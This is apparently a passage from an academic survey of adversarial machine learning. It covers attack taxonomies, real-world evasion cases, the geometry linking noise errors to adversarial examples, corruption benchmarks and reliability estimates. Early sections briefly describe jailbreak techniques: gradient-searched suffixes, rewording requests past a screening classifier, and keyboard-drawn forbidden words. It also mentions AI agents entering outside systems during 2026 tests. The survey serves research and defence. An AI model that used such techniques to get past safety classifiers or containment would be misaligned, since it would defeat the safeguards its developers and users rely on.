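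A *jailbreak* is a prompt that a user writes to get around restrictions on the model's output. Vassilev and colleagues added a fourth goal, misuse enablement, for attacks like this. The traditional three don't fit well, since a model can help someone do harm while running normally and leaking no confidential information.

| Attack | When it acts | What the attacker must control | What it harms |
|---|---|---|---|
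| Evasion | Deployment | The input | Integrity |
| Poisoning | Training | Some training data, or the parameters | Availability or integrity |
| Backdoor | Training, then deployment | Training data or code, and the input | Integrity |
| Model extraction | Deployment | Queries | Confidentiality of the model |
| Membership inference | Deployment | Queries | Confidentiality of the training data |
| Indirect prompt injection | Deployment | Something the model reads | Any of the three |
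| Jailbreak | Deployment | The attacker's own prompts | Limits on misuse |

Vassilev and colleagues trace many of these weaknesses to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel. They compare this to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. A model that follows an instruction planted in an email has read the text correctly, but a human assistant would also know that the instruction came from a stranger.

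Prompt injection can still fit the definition of evasion. Let x be the user's request and the retrieved documents, S(x) the set of versions of x in which a third party has added text to one of the documents, and y the action the user asked for. The injection succeeds if the model does something other than y. Attackers can even use the same search methods. Some follow gradients to find a string of characters that, when added to a forbidden request, makes the model begin its reply with "Sure".

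Evasion differs from prompt injection in what makes an output correct. The true label of a stop sign is the same whoever put stickers on it, but the right response to "forward these messages" depends on who wrote it, which may not be clear from the text alone. A model could therefore interpret every document correctly and still be open to injection, so Vassilev and colleagues suggest that designers assume some injections will succeed and limit what a model can do once it has read untrusted text.

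Jailbreaks can come closer to evasion. Many developers use a separate classifier to screen requests, and a user may reword a harmful request until the classifier passes it, much as a malware author alters a program until a virus scanner passes it. The NIST taxonomy is inconsistent on this point. Its index of attacks on generative AI has no entry for evasion, but its discussion of evasion includes an attack in which the user draws a forbidden word in keyboard characters to get a harmful answer from a chatbot.

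Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025), in *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, object to other overlaps in the NIST index. Model poisoning has three separate identifiers, and two entries describe the same prompt-injection attack with different objectives. They instead sort attacks by technique into eleven types, with jailbreaks under prompt injection and evasion as its own type. This classification is easier to use, but technique doesn't always separate evasion from jailbreaks either, since a gradient search can produce both an adversarial image and a jailbreak.

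### Safety or security?

Both AI safety and AI security researchers treat adversarial robustness as part of their field. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) proposes dividing the fields by intent. It defines AI safety as the property of avoiding unintended harm despite uncertainty about a system's inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. It defines AI security as the property of withstanding intentional attacks while preserving confidentiality, integrity and availability.

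They illustrate this with a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can attach a checksum, a number computed from the message, and the receiver can recompute it to detect accidental damage. Someone who alters the message on purpose can compute a new checksum to match. The receiver can detect this only if the sender instead attaches a code that depends on a secret key. Accidental damage and deliberate tampering might produce the same altered message, but a check designed for chance errors fails against a person who knows how it works.

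Under this division, snow on a stop sign is a safety problem, while stickers on it are a security problem, and Lin and colleagues list evasion under security. Kiribuchi and colleagues instead treat AI security as a subset of AI safety. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers count adversarial robustness as a safety problem, and that the International AI Safety Report of 2025 includes malicious use among safety risks. The 2004 definition of safety is based on consequences, regardless of their cause. Institutional names have changed too, with the UK's AI Safety Institute becoming the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

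None of these schemes classifies evasion neatly. If safety and security are distinguished by intent, a camera's recording of a sign may not be enough to tell which field the failure belongs to. If they are distinguished by consequences, a misread stop sign is a safety matter but a spam email that gets past a filter usually isn't, although the attacker may have used the same search in both cases. If security is part of safety, the spam email is also a safety problem, and "safe" then means little more than "works properly".

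Lin and colleagues partly anticipate this by pointing out that safety flaws can create security risks and that security breaches can cause safety failures, as when someone hijacks a car and crashes it. On their account, the stop sign attack involves both fields, and intent describes only part of it, because the attacker deliberately exploits an accidental weakness and may cause the kind of collision that safety engineers try to prevent.

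### How often attackers use evasion

Vassilev and colleagues put the number of papers on adversarial machine learning at more than 11,000 between 2021 and July 2024, but there are far fewer records of real attacks.

At a research seminar in July 2022, several participants from industry said that "real attackers guess". Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) followed this up in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* with three case studies and a literature review. They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient computations.

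They then obtained data from a cybersecurity company whose deep-learning system detects phishing pages, the fake websites that criminals use to steal passwords. The detector sends pages it cannot classify with confidence to human analysts. Apruzzese and colleagues put the number of such pages in July 2022 at about 9,000, though Vassilev and colleagues give 4,600 in their summary of the case. Most of the pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a set of 100 that seemed to be evading the detector, the attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking or blurring images, which Apruzzese and colleagues note have been around for decades.

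However, the sample contains only pages on which the detector was uncertain, whereas gradient attacks can produce high-confidence errors, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' experiment on handwritten digits. A phishing page that caused such an error would never have reached the analysts. The phishing study answers the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

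Their second case is Facebook's spam detection, which has several layers that mix machine learning with other methods. An attacker has to get past every layer to deliver spam. The early layers block large-scale attacks, including those that depend on sending many queries, so few events reach the layer where deep learning is most useful. The system also delays its response, so attackers can't learn quickly from its decisions.

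The third case is a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that query counts, which researchers usually use to measure the effort an attack takes, leave out the attacker's time and skill. Of 1,549 papers at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, they classified 88 as adversarial machine learning, and only three of those gave any cost in dollars.

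This evidence is about how attackers evade models, not whether they do. Under the general definition, someone who crops a logo so that a detector will miss it has produced an adversarial example, even without calculating anything. Evasion in this sense is common. ID.me, a company that verifies identities for US state agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks in the second half of 2020, when people were trying to claim pandemic unemployment benefits fraudulently. People used masks, deepfakes or pictures of someone else. Federal prosecutors later said that a man had used wigs to get fake driving licences past ID.me's checks as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

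Vassilev and colleagues list fewer real cases of poisoning, which they consider difficult because it requires some control over training. Their examples include Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users corrupted in less than a day in 2016, and large campaigns to mislead Gmail's spam filter. In every case they list, the model kept learning from new data after release.

*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), a questionnaire study of people who work with machine learning, suggests that evasion and poisoning both occur in practice. It also cites 15 earlier interviews that found evidence of rudimentary attacks, and a study of 83 practitioners whose awareness of security was low overall. Low awareness makes such reports hard to interpret, since people may overlook real attacks or mistake ordinary errors for them. An earlier interview study, *Adversarial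 Machine Learning* (2020), found that most of 28 organisations lacked the tools to detect attacks on their models or respond to them. Interviewees in that study ranked poisoning as their biggest worry, which is surprising given the documented cases.

More recent work mostly repeats the 2022 position rather than testing it. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that outsiders can neither see the gradients of a model that detects network intruders nor easily query it, so the drawbacks of most defences against gradient attacks outweigh their benefits there. To support its claim that real gradient attacks are absent, it cites Apruzzese's group and adds no new count. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) takes the objection into account by modelling an attacker who runs the same kind of search but picks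 changes at random instead of using the gradient. On that view, real attackers differ from laboratory ones mainly in efficiency. The 2026 incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's own agents entered outside systems during tests were failures of containment, not evasion.

Gradient attacks may also be rare partly because current defences are weak. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that attackers choose the easiest method that works. Attackers don't need to compute gradients while cropping a logo is enough to evade a detector, but a detector that reliably recognised cropped logos would give them a reason to try something more sophisticated. The past frequency of gradient attacks is therefore a poor guide to how common they would be after defences improve.

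None of these sources gives the share of a system's inputs that come from attackers. ID.me's count of 80,000 attempts, for instance, comes without the total number of checks. A phishing detector meets hostile inputs all the time, while the real-world cases of evasion that Vassilev and colleagues list include none involving road signs. A designer weighing a defence could therefore be fairly confident that the attackers' share of a phishing detector's inputs exceeds a threshold like the 7.1 percent in Goodfellow's comparison. But that threshold applied only to attackers of one specified type, not to people who crop logos or wear wigs.

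## How evasion differs from errors on noisy and unfamiliar inputs

Networks also make mistakes when nobody is attacking them, as with the stop sign under snow. A defence against attackers could be worth having even where attackers are rare if it also prevented these mistakes, but it would be harder to justify if it caused more of them. Researchers have found evidence of both effects, depending on which ordinary mistakes they counted.

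### Sources of ordinary error

The simplest disturbance is random noise. In *Gaussian* noise, every pixel changes by an independent random amount drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. The curve's standard deviation, σ, sets the typical size of the change. Camera sensors produce similar noise in low light.

*Common corruptions* include blur, fog, snow, low contrast and the artifacts of file compression. The usual tests, CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, come from Hendrycks and Dietterich, who applied 15 corruptions at five levels of severity to the test pictures of CIFAR-10 and the much larger ImageNet. Small details of these tests can change the results a lot. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) ran one network on ImageNet pictures with the most severe Gaussian noise. It was 57 percent accurate when they added the noise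 themselves, but 10 percent accurate on the published files, which had also gone through JPEG compression, a difference people can barely see.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, call a distribution shift *synthetic* if someone modified existing pictures to test robustness and *natural* if the pictures are unmodified. In a natural shift, the pictures differ from the training data in how or where people took them. One example is ImageNetV2, a test set that researchers collected to reproduce the original ImageNet test set. People label the two sets about equally well, but all 78 ordinary networks that Taori and colleagues tested did worse on the new one.

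A network can also rely on a misleading cue, a pattern that correlates with the label in the training data but is not what the label means. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) describes a version of MNIST in which the position of a single pixel reveals the digit. Networks trained on it do poorly once the pixel is removed. Texture is a more realistic cue. It predicts the label well in clear photographs, but weather or compression easily distorts it. Yin and colleagues also filtered ImageNet pictures until people could see almost nothing in them, and a network trained and tested on these pictures still classified about half of them correctly.

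Misleading cues are a cause of errors rather than a separate kind of input. They can make a network fail under corruption or natural shift, and an attacker can also exploit them. The giveaway pixel is an extreme case of what Ilyas and colleagues call a non-robust feature.

| Source of error | What determines it | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Chance | Average accuracy at a given σ |
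| Common corruption | Weather, cameras, software | Average accuracy over a list of corruptions |
| Natural shift | Where and how people take the pictures | Accuracy on a newly collected test set |
| Misleading cue | What the network learned from its training data | Accuracy when the cue is missing or wrong |
| Evasion | An attacker, usually by looking for the network's errors | Accuracy under the strongest attack tried |

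### How much is wrong, and how near

Ford and colleagues define two kinds of robustness using the *error set* E, which contains every input that the network gets wrong. Let p be the distribution of ordinary pictures, q the distribution of pictures after some random corruption, and d(x, E) the distance from x to the nearest point in E. Then

corruption robustness = P<sub>x∼q</sub>[x ∉ E]

adversarial robustness = P<sub>x∼p</sub>[d(x, E) > ε]

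For a given image, corruption robustness measures how likely a corruption is to produce an input that the network misclassifies, while adversarial robustness measures the distance to the nearest misclassified input. *Training Robust Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Noise Propagation* (Liu, Liu et al., 2019) describes this as the contrast between average-case and worst-case performance. Both definitions assume that the change to the image does not alter its true label.

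In principle, either number can be good while the other is bad. The error set might include a thin region that reaches almost to x, which random noise would hardly ever hit but an attacker could search for. Or it might fill a large region farther from x, where heavy noise often lands but a small change cannot reach.

### The argument for a single cause

Ford and colleagues argue that in practice the two numbers are closely linked, because adversarial examples and errors in noise belong to the same region. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

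1. Image classifiers get a small share of noisy pictures wrong.
2. Near a typical picture, the boundary of the error set is roughly flat, as it would be for a linear classifier.
3. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a flat boundary that cuts off even a small share of the noisy versions of a picture must pass very close to the picture itself.
4. Errors should therefore lie about as close to ordinary pictures as attacks find them, and researchers don't need to suppose that networks have strangely shaped boundaries.

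The third premise is a piece of geometry. Suppose the boundary is a flat surface at distance d from the picture x, and add Gaussian noise z, with standard deviation σ, to the picture's n numbers. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the picture across it. If u is the direction of the boundary, written as a vector of length 1, that part is

u·z = u<sub>1</sub>z<sub>1</sub> + u<sub>2</sub>z<sub>2</sub> + … + u<sub>n</sub>z<sub>n</sub>

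This is a sum of independent Gaussian terms, so it is also Gaussian. Its variance is σ²(u<sub>1</sub>² + … + u<sub>n</sub>²), which equals σ² because u has length 1. So the noise moves the picture towards or away from the boundary by an amount with standard deviation σ, however many pixels there are.

The noisy picture is wrong when u·z is greater than d. Let Φ(t) be the probability that a Gaussian number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below t. The error rate in noise, μ, is then

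μ = P[u·z > d] = Φ(−d/σ)

and solving for d gives

d = −σΦ<sup>−1</sup>(μ)

The result is positive whenever μ is below one half, since Φ<sup>−1</sup>(μ) is then negative.

Ford and colleagues work through an example with an error rate of 1 percent at σ = 0.1. Φ<sup>−1</sup>(0.01) is about −2.33, so for a linear classifier the nearest error is at a distance of about 0.23. Each of the noise's n components has an average square of σ², so the noise has a typical length of σ√n. With only three components, that would be 0.17, less than the distance to the nearest error. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 components, so the typical length is 5.54. The nearest error is therefore more than 20 times closer to the original than a typical noisy picture is, even though the classifier gets 99 out of 100 noisy pictures right.

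The same effect appeared in the earlier example of a linear classifier with 1,000 inputs, where random changes mostly cancelled out while chosen ones added up.

The second premise, that boundaries are roughly flat, has to be tested by measurement. For each test picture, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which a network got 1 percent of the noisy versions wrong, then used projected gradient descent to look for the nearest error. If boundaries were flat, the distance to that error would be 2.33 times the noise level. They tested ordinary networks and networks trained on noisy pictures on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10. For most pictures, the distance was close to this prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated the most, with errors further away than its performance in noise would predict.

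For a single picture, the error rate under noise can be a poor guide to the distance of the nearest error. With noise of σ = 0.08 added to one photograph of a panda, an ImageNet network answered "miniature poodle" 0.1 percent of the time. If the boundary were flat, the nearest poodle error would be at a distance of 0.246, and a targeted attack found one at 0.189. But an attack allowed to produce any wrong label found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the distance predicted for poodle. A picture can have many boundaries around it, one for each wrong label, and noise that mostly crosses one of them reveals little about the others. The distances found by attacks are also only upper bounds, since an attack may miss a closer error.

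### A bound that holds for any network

Ford and colleagues' second argument does not need flat boundaries. It uses a relative of the old problem of fencing off a given area with as little fence as possible, for which the best shape is a circle. The *Gaussian isoperimetric inequality* concerns sets that random noise hits with a given probability μ. It states which of these sets gains the least probability when one adds a border of width ε all the way around. The answer is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat surface. For any error set E and a noisy picture x drawn from q, this gives

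P<sub>x∼q</sub>[d(x, E) ≤ ε] ≥ Φ(Φ<sup>−1</sup>(μ) + ε/σ)

The right-hand side reaches one half when ε = −σΦ<sup>−1</sup>(μ), the same distance as in the linear case. At least half of the noisy pictures must therefore be within this distance of an error, whatever the network's design or training. For example, if the error rate is 1 percent at σ = 0.1, at least half of them are within 0.23 of an error.

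Ford and colleagues tested how close real networks come to this limit by making 1,000 noisy versions of each test picture and running a 200-step attack on every version. All five networks, trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, were near the limit, so they could hardly have been more robust around noisy pictures given how often they erred in noise. Adversarial training pushed errors further away on CIFAR-10, but mostly by reducing the error rate in noise.

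A network already near the bound can improve only by lowering its error rate in noise. Even for noise with σ = 0.6, that rate would have to be below 10<sup>−15</sup> to keep errors more than a distance of 5 away, and on ImageNet people can hardly see changes of that size. Training on noisy pictures does not bring the error rate close to that level. A CIFAR-10 network that Ford and colleagues trained at σ = 0.15 was right on 99.9 percent of noisy training pictures but only 77.5 percent of noisy test pictures. No one could confirm an error rate of 10<sup>−15</sup> by sampling either, because it would take more than a million billion noisy pictures.

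The bound has two limits. First, it applies only to noisy pictures, not clean ones. An error set could in theory leave a wide error-free space around the clean picture and begin just where the noisy versions lie, so the claim about clean pictures still depends on the measurements of flatness. Second, although frequent errors in noise guarantee that some errors are near, errors can also be near when noise rarely produces them, because a very thin error region could lie close by and seldom be hit by random noise.

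The argument also does not explain why the error region exists. Ilyas and colleagues' account of non-robust features could explain this and still be consistent with Ford and colleagues' geometry.

The link can serve as a quick check on proposed defences. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that other researchers had already shown not to work, including compressing images and randomly resizing them, and found that none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. They conclude that people should be highly skeptical of a defence that resists small attacks but shows no gain on other disturbances.

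The check can also give a false alarm. The adversarially trained MNIST network from Mądry's group resists small attacks, but it was only 78.2 percent accurate in Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, compared with 96.9 percent for an ordinary network. When random pixels were turned black, its accuracy was 27.5 percent, compared with 81.4 percent for the ordinary network. Ford and colleagues explain that the adversarially trained network seems to have learned to round each pixel to black or white, which removes small changes but makes its decision boundary far from flat.

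### Corruptions that adversarial training makes worse

Gaussian noise is only one kind of disturbance, so Yin and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks on all 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. One network had ordinary training, one trained on pictures with Gaussian noise, and one had adversarial training. A fourth used AutoAugment, a mixture of picture transformations tuned only for accuracy on ordinary pictures. Yin and colleagues removed the brightness and contrast changes from that mixture because they also appear in the test. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the five severities for each corruption.

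| Test pictures | Ordinary | Gaussian noise | Adversarial | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96 | 94 | 87 | 97 |
| Glass blur | 57 | 80 | 80 | 76 |
| Shot noise | 68 | 92 | 83 | 78 |
| Pixelation | 73 | 90 | 85 | 71 |
| Brightness | 95 | 92 | 87 | 96 |
| Contrast | 82 | 57 | 77 | 95 |
| Fog | 90 | 72 | 73 | 95 |
| Average of all 15 corruptions | 77 | 83 | 81 | 86 |

Adversarial training helped considerably against noise, blur and pixelation and raised the average by four points, but it made the network worse in fog and low contrast. The losses are largest at the highest severity, where Ford and colleagues had already found that adversarial training cut accuracy from 85.7 to 55.3 percent for contrast and from 76.6 to 44.2 percent for fog.

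It also reduced accuracy on clean pictures, raising the error rate from 3.7 to 12.8 percent. A system that receives mostly clean pictures would gain resistance to attack but make over three times as many mistakes.

Whether the adversarially trained network is more robust to corruption overall depends on how one averages the results. It had higher average accuracy than the ordinary network but a worse *mean corruption error*, the benchmark's own score. This score is the average, over 15 corruptions, of the network's error rate divided by a baseline network's. With the ordinary network as the baseline at 100, the adversarially trained network scored 108 and AutoAugment scored 64. The ratios give extra weight to corruptions that the baseline handles well. Adversarial training raised the error rate for brightness from 5.1 to 13.0 percent, a ratio of 2.6, and lowered it for glass blur from 43.2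 to 19.8 percent, a ratio of 0.46.

Yin and colleagues explain the pattern by frequency. Any picture can be written as a sum of wave patterns, some varying sharply from one pixel to the next (high frequency) and others varying gradually across the whole picture (low frequency). Noise contains more high-frequency variation than natural pictures do, and blur mostly alters high frequencies, while fog and low contrast mainly affect low ones. When the researchers added one wave pattern at a time to 1,000 test pictures, the ordinary network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training and noise training made networks much less sensitive to high frequencies but more sensitive to the lowest, because these networks had come to depend on the low-frequency information that fog disturbs. Tsuzuku and Sato described similar patterns in the same year as Yin and colleagues, according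 to *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023).

The frequency explanation is incomplete. If only frequency mattered, training on noise with the same frequencies as fog should improve accuracy in fog. When Yin and colleagues tried this, accuracy in the thickest fog fell from 74 to 46 percent. They suggest that networks can learn to ignore high frequencies fairly easily but not low ones, because natural pictures carry most of their information in the low ones.

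Some wave patterns are also effective attacks. Adding a single large wave pattern to ImageNet pictures cut accuracy below 10 percent, although people could still recognise what was in the pictures. An attacker who used such a pattern would not need to search for a new one for every picture.

The trade-offs may come from particular training methods rather than from robustness itself. AutoAugment matched or beat ordinary training on everything in the table except pixelation. Liu and colleagues report that adding adversarial noise to a network's inner layers during training, instead of only to its input, improved results both under attack and on CIFAR-10-C. Yin and colleagues still found frequencies at which AutoAugment worsened results, and they expect new methods to have new weaknesses.

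### From altered pictures to new ones

CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C contain ordinary test images that software has altered. Taori and colleagues studied whether robustness to such changes carries over to natural shifts. They tested 204 ImageNet networks in 213 settings, which included corruptions, attacks and seven natural shifts. Eighty-six of the networks used some technique meant to increase robustness.

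They first needed a measure that separates robustness from accuracy. Suppose network A gets 80 percent on the standard test set and 75 percent on a shifted one, while network B gets 90 and 76 percent. B does slightly better on the shifted set, but mainly because it is better at everything. Across ordinary networks, accuracy on the standard set predicts accuracy on the shifted set almost exactly for ImageNetV2. Taori and colleagues therefore define *effective robustness* as the amount by which a network beats that prediction:

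ρ(f) = acc<sub>2</sub>(f) − β(acc<sub>1</sub>(f))

Here acc<sub>1</sub> and acc<sub>2</sub> are the network's accuracy on the standard and shifted sets, and β(acc<sub>1</sub>) is the shifted-set accuracy expected of an ordinary network with the same standard accuracy. A technique could raise ρ while making a network worse on both sets. The paper therefore also reports *relative robustness*, the change in acc<sub>2</sub> when the technique is applied to a given network, and counts a technique as useful only if both ρ and relative robustness are positive.

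Robustness to altered pictures was a poor predictor of robustness to ImageNetV2. Its correlation with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was 0.24 for corruptions and −0.05 for attacks. Most networks that did well on these synthetic tests were about as accurate on the new pictures as their standard accuracy predicted. Training on far more data helped somewhat, but at best it narrowed the accuracy gap between the two test sets from 8.6 to 7.5 percentage points. Some networks trained on much more data gained nothing, including one trained on 300 million pictures.

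Adversarial training did better on two of the natural shifts, both made from video. Taori and colleagues took sets of neighbouring frames that look nearly the same to people and scored each network on its worst frame in each set. Adversarially trained networks averaged 6.7 and 4.9 points of effective robustness on the two collections. This makes sense because picking the worst of several nearly identical frames is the closest that natural pictures come to an evasion attack. But these networks started from lower accuracy, and their relative robustness was negative on average, at −8.5 and −0.7 points for one common architecture, so an ordinary network usually still got more of the worst frames right.

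Adversarial training had a clearer success on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. One adversarially trained network with added noise-removing layers had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7. Adversarial training can therefore help with a natural shift, but a good score under attack does not reliably show that it has helped.

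Taori and colleagues present evidence against assuming that a model that does well under attack or corruption will also perform dependably on new pictures. They still call attacks a genuine security problem, whatever the correlations, and do not conclude that researchers should stop studying them.

### Do larger models change this?

The networks in these studies are small by current standards, and newer ones train on billions of pictures from the web. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that such collections already include blurred, foggy and heavily compressed photographs. A high score on ImageNet-C may therefore reflect training on similar corruptions rather than an ability to handle unfamiliar ones.

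Researchers designed six image distortions that should be rare even on the web. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of smaller, unrelated pictures, and another cuts it into bent vertical lines. They tested 58 vision models, along with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and compared them with 19 people in a laboratory. Models that scored almost the same on ImageNet-C differed widely on the new test. The best models matched or beat the best people, whereas earlier studies usually found that people did better. Average performance on unfamiliar distortions has clearly improved, at least among the best models. But nobody searched for distortions to defeat a particular model, so the result does not show that these models are harder to attack.

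The same caution applies to *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025), which tested 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion pictures. Its six types of "attack" include random changes, geometric masks, pasted objects, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, and none involves a search tailored to each picture and model. Ten times as much training data was associated with a failure rate about 3 percentage points lower. At that rate, going from the smallest dataset to the largest would lower the failure rate by only about 13 points, about the same as the difference associated with a model ten times larger. Data quality seemed to matter more than quantity. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, failed 10.3 percent of the time, slightly less than models trained on about 155 times as much data.

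*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 openly available vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and answer in text, in 133 corrupted settings. On a benchmark of questions that depend heavily on the picture, a severe loss of brightness lowered accuracy by an average of 1.6 points, while a mild glass blur that people would hardly mind lowered it by 8.1. The worst settings resampled or stretched the picture and lowered accuracy by up to 34 points. One model lost 33.1 points in its worst setting and 43.6 when it got no picture. Turning pictures upside down did more harm than 39 of the 42 corruptions at their highest severity.

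Saxena and colleagues did not find that larger models were consistently more robust, which seems to conflict with Zimmerli and colleagues' result. But Saxena and colleagues' models ranged only from 4 to 30 billion parameters, and the two groups used different pictures and tasks. Both groups measured average performance. How bad a picture looks to people is evidently a poor guide to whether these models will get it wrong, so a designer who tested only the worst-looking pictures would miss some of the worst failures. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) argues that such benchmarks mostly test perception, and extends the tests to models that reason before answering, using misleading visual cues as well as corruptions.

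The most direct recent evidence on whether one kind of robustness carries over to another comes from CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with text. Many vision-language models reuse its image encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers. Several groups have given this encoder further adversarial training, and the old trade-offs have reappeared. *LORE* (2025) reports that one such version, FARE, lost substantial accuracy on ImageNet-C. The paper's own method kept much more accuracy and did better than the original CLIP on compressed pictures, which again suggests that the size of the loss depends on the training method. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) gives a possible reason for the loss. Adversarial training makes the encoder far less sensitive to small pixel changes, which also makes it less able to represent what is in the picture. The paper advises against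 relying on such training alone.

Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, tested 22 models, including ordinary CLIP and six adversarially trained versions. One test used ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that an older network got wrong. Another used photographs of objects with the wrong word attached on a printed or handwritten label. The adversarially trained versions averaged 34.2 percent on the first and 31.6 percent on the second, and did worse than ordinary CLIP on both. SigLIP2, a newer model without adversarial training, did best in nearly every test.

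Jia and colleagues describe the two kinds of CLIP as comparable on ordinary ImageNet pictures, but elsewhere report that the robust versions often do worse on standard benchmarks. Without a correction like Taori and colleagues', it is hard to tell how much of the difference is due to lower accuracy. The wrong-label pictures are still a problem for anyone using these encoders for security, because attaching a label is itself an evasion attack that needs only a pen and a sticky note, and training against tiny pixel changes gave no protection against it.

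## Whether adversarial robustness can be measured as reliability

A network's errors under attack and its errors in ordinary use can move in opposite directions, so anyone who relies on the network needs to know about both. Reliability engineers already have a measure that is meant to cover everything that happens to a system in use. There is a short argument for extending it to attacks:

1. Reliability is the probability of correct service under stated conditions of use.
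2. Where people try to fool a system, their attempts are part of its conditions of use.
3. Resistance to those attempts is therefore part of reliability.

The first premise is the usual numerical reading of the 2004 definition. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) adopted the second in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, when they proposed measuring security the way engineers measure reliability. They count the population of attackers as part of a system's usage environment, along with its normal operation. They also hold that any reliability figure describes a system together with a particular environment, not the system alone.

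The argument is hard to fault as a matter of definition. But measuring this part of reliability also requires knowing how probable each input is, including the inputs that attackers will choose.

### Operational profiles and statistical testing

A system's *operational profile* is the probability distribution of the inputs it will meet in use. For a sign classifier, it would give how likely the next sign is to be a stop sign, to be poorly lit, or to have snow on it. Suppose a network misreads 2 percent of clear signs and 30 percent of snowy ones. It would misread 2.28 percent of all signs in a town where one in 100 has snow on it, and 4.8 percent where one in ten does.

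If Op(x) is the probability density of the next input x, the probability of misclassification per input is

λ = ∫ 1[f<sub>θ</sub>(x) ≠ y] Op(x) dx

The bracketed term is 1 when the network gets x wrong and 0 when it gets x right, so λ is the share of the profile that the network gets wrong.

In statistical testing, an engineer estimates λ by drawing inputs at random from the profile and counting the failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. For p = 1/10,000, this chance falls to 5 percent when n is about 30,000. An engineer who sees no failures in 30,000 random tests can therefore claim with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, because a system with a higher rate would pass every test less than 5 percent of the time. If one test fails, the same claim requires about 47,400 tests in total.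 Claiming a rate below 1 in a million with the same confidence requires about 3 million tests without a failure.

The calculation assumes that the network stays the same, that somebody knows the right answer to every test and, above all, that future inputs will come from the same distribution as the tests. Ordinary accuracy testing also relies on this last assumption, using the test set in place of the profile. The test set often matches the profile poorly, because developers tend to collect similar numbers of examples of every class so that the network learns them all, while drivers see some kinds of sign more often than others.

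### Building an estimate from small cells

Thirty thousand labelled pictures are expensive, and each one tests the network at a single point. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, tried to learn more from each label by also testing the inputs around it. They divide the input space into m small cells, estimate the network's error rate λ<sub>i</sub> in each cell, and weight it by Op<sub>i</sub>, the probability that the next input falls in that cell:

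λ = Op<sub>1</sub>λ<sub>1</sub> + Op<sub>2</sub>λ<sub>2</sub> + … + Op<sub>m</sub>λ<sub>m</sub>

If three cells have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and error rates of 0, 1 and 20 percent, λ is 2.2 percent. The unweighted average error rate is 7 percent, which exaggerates the problem because inputs reach the worst cell least often.

The error rates have to be measured against the true label. A network that labels every picture "dog" is perfectly robust by some definitions, because altering a picture never changes the output, but it is useless. Zhao and colleagues therefore count an input as correct only if the network gives it the true label.

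The extra inputs are unlabelled, so the method infers their labels. It relies on an earlier observation that, in common image datasets, pictures with different true labels are at least a distance 2r apart, where r is usually three to seven times the ε used in robustness studies. If the cells are smaller than r, everything in a cell should have the same true label, so one labelled picture is enough to label the whole cell.

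Zhao and colleagues' main worked example comes from a challenge set by the engineering company Siemens Mobility, in which a network has to sort points in a 1 × 1 square into two classes, which can be thought of as red and green traffic lights. Points of different classes were at least about 0.004 apart, so the researchers divided the square into 250 × 250 cells. They estimated the probability of an input falling in each cell with a standard technique that puts a smooth bump on every data point and adds up the bumps. They then tested the network on random points from each cell.

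A cell that contains data from both classes counts as completely wrong, which is cautious. A cell with no data gets the label the network most often gives to points there. This is much less cautious, because a cell the network gets entirely wrong counts as entirely right.

The method rests on six assumptions:

- The estimates of the cells' error rates and probabilities are independent of one another.
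- A minimum separation r exists, and the available data are enough to estimate it.
- The data are a random sample from the operational profile.
- All inputs in a cell smaller than r have the same true label.
- The network does better than random guessing in every cell.
- Inputs are spread evenly within each cell.

Zhao and colleagues call the first assumption hard to justify and accept that the third may fail in practice. They suggest fitting the profile to unlabelled data from earlier use or simulation, which would be easier to collect. The fifth assumption fails if the network does very badly in some region, and they would have people label such regions if someone could find them.

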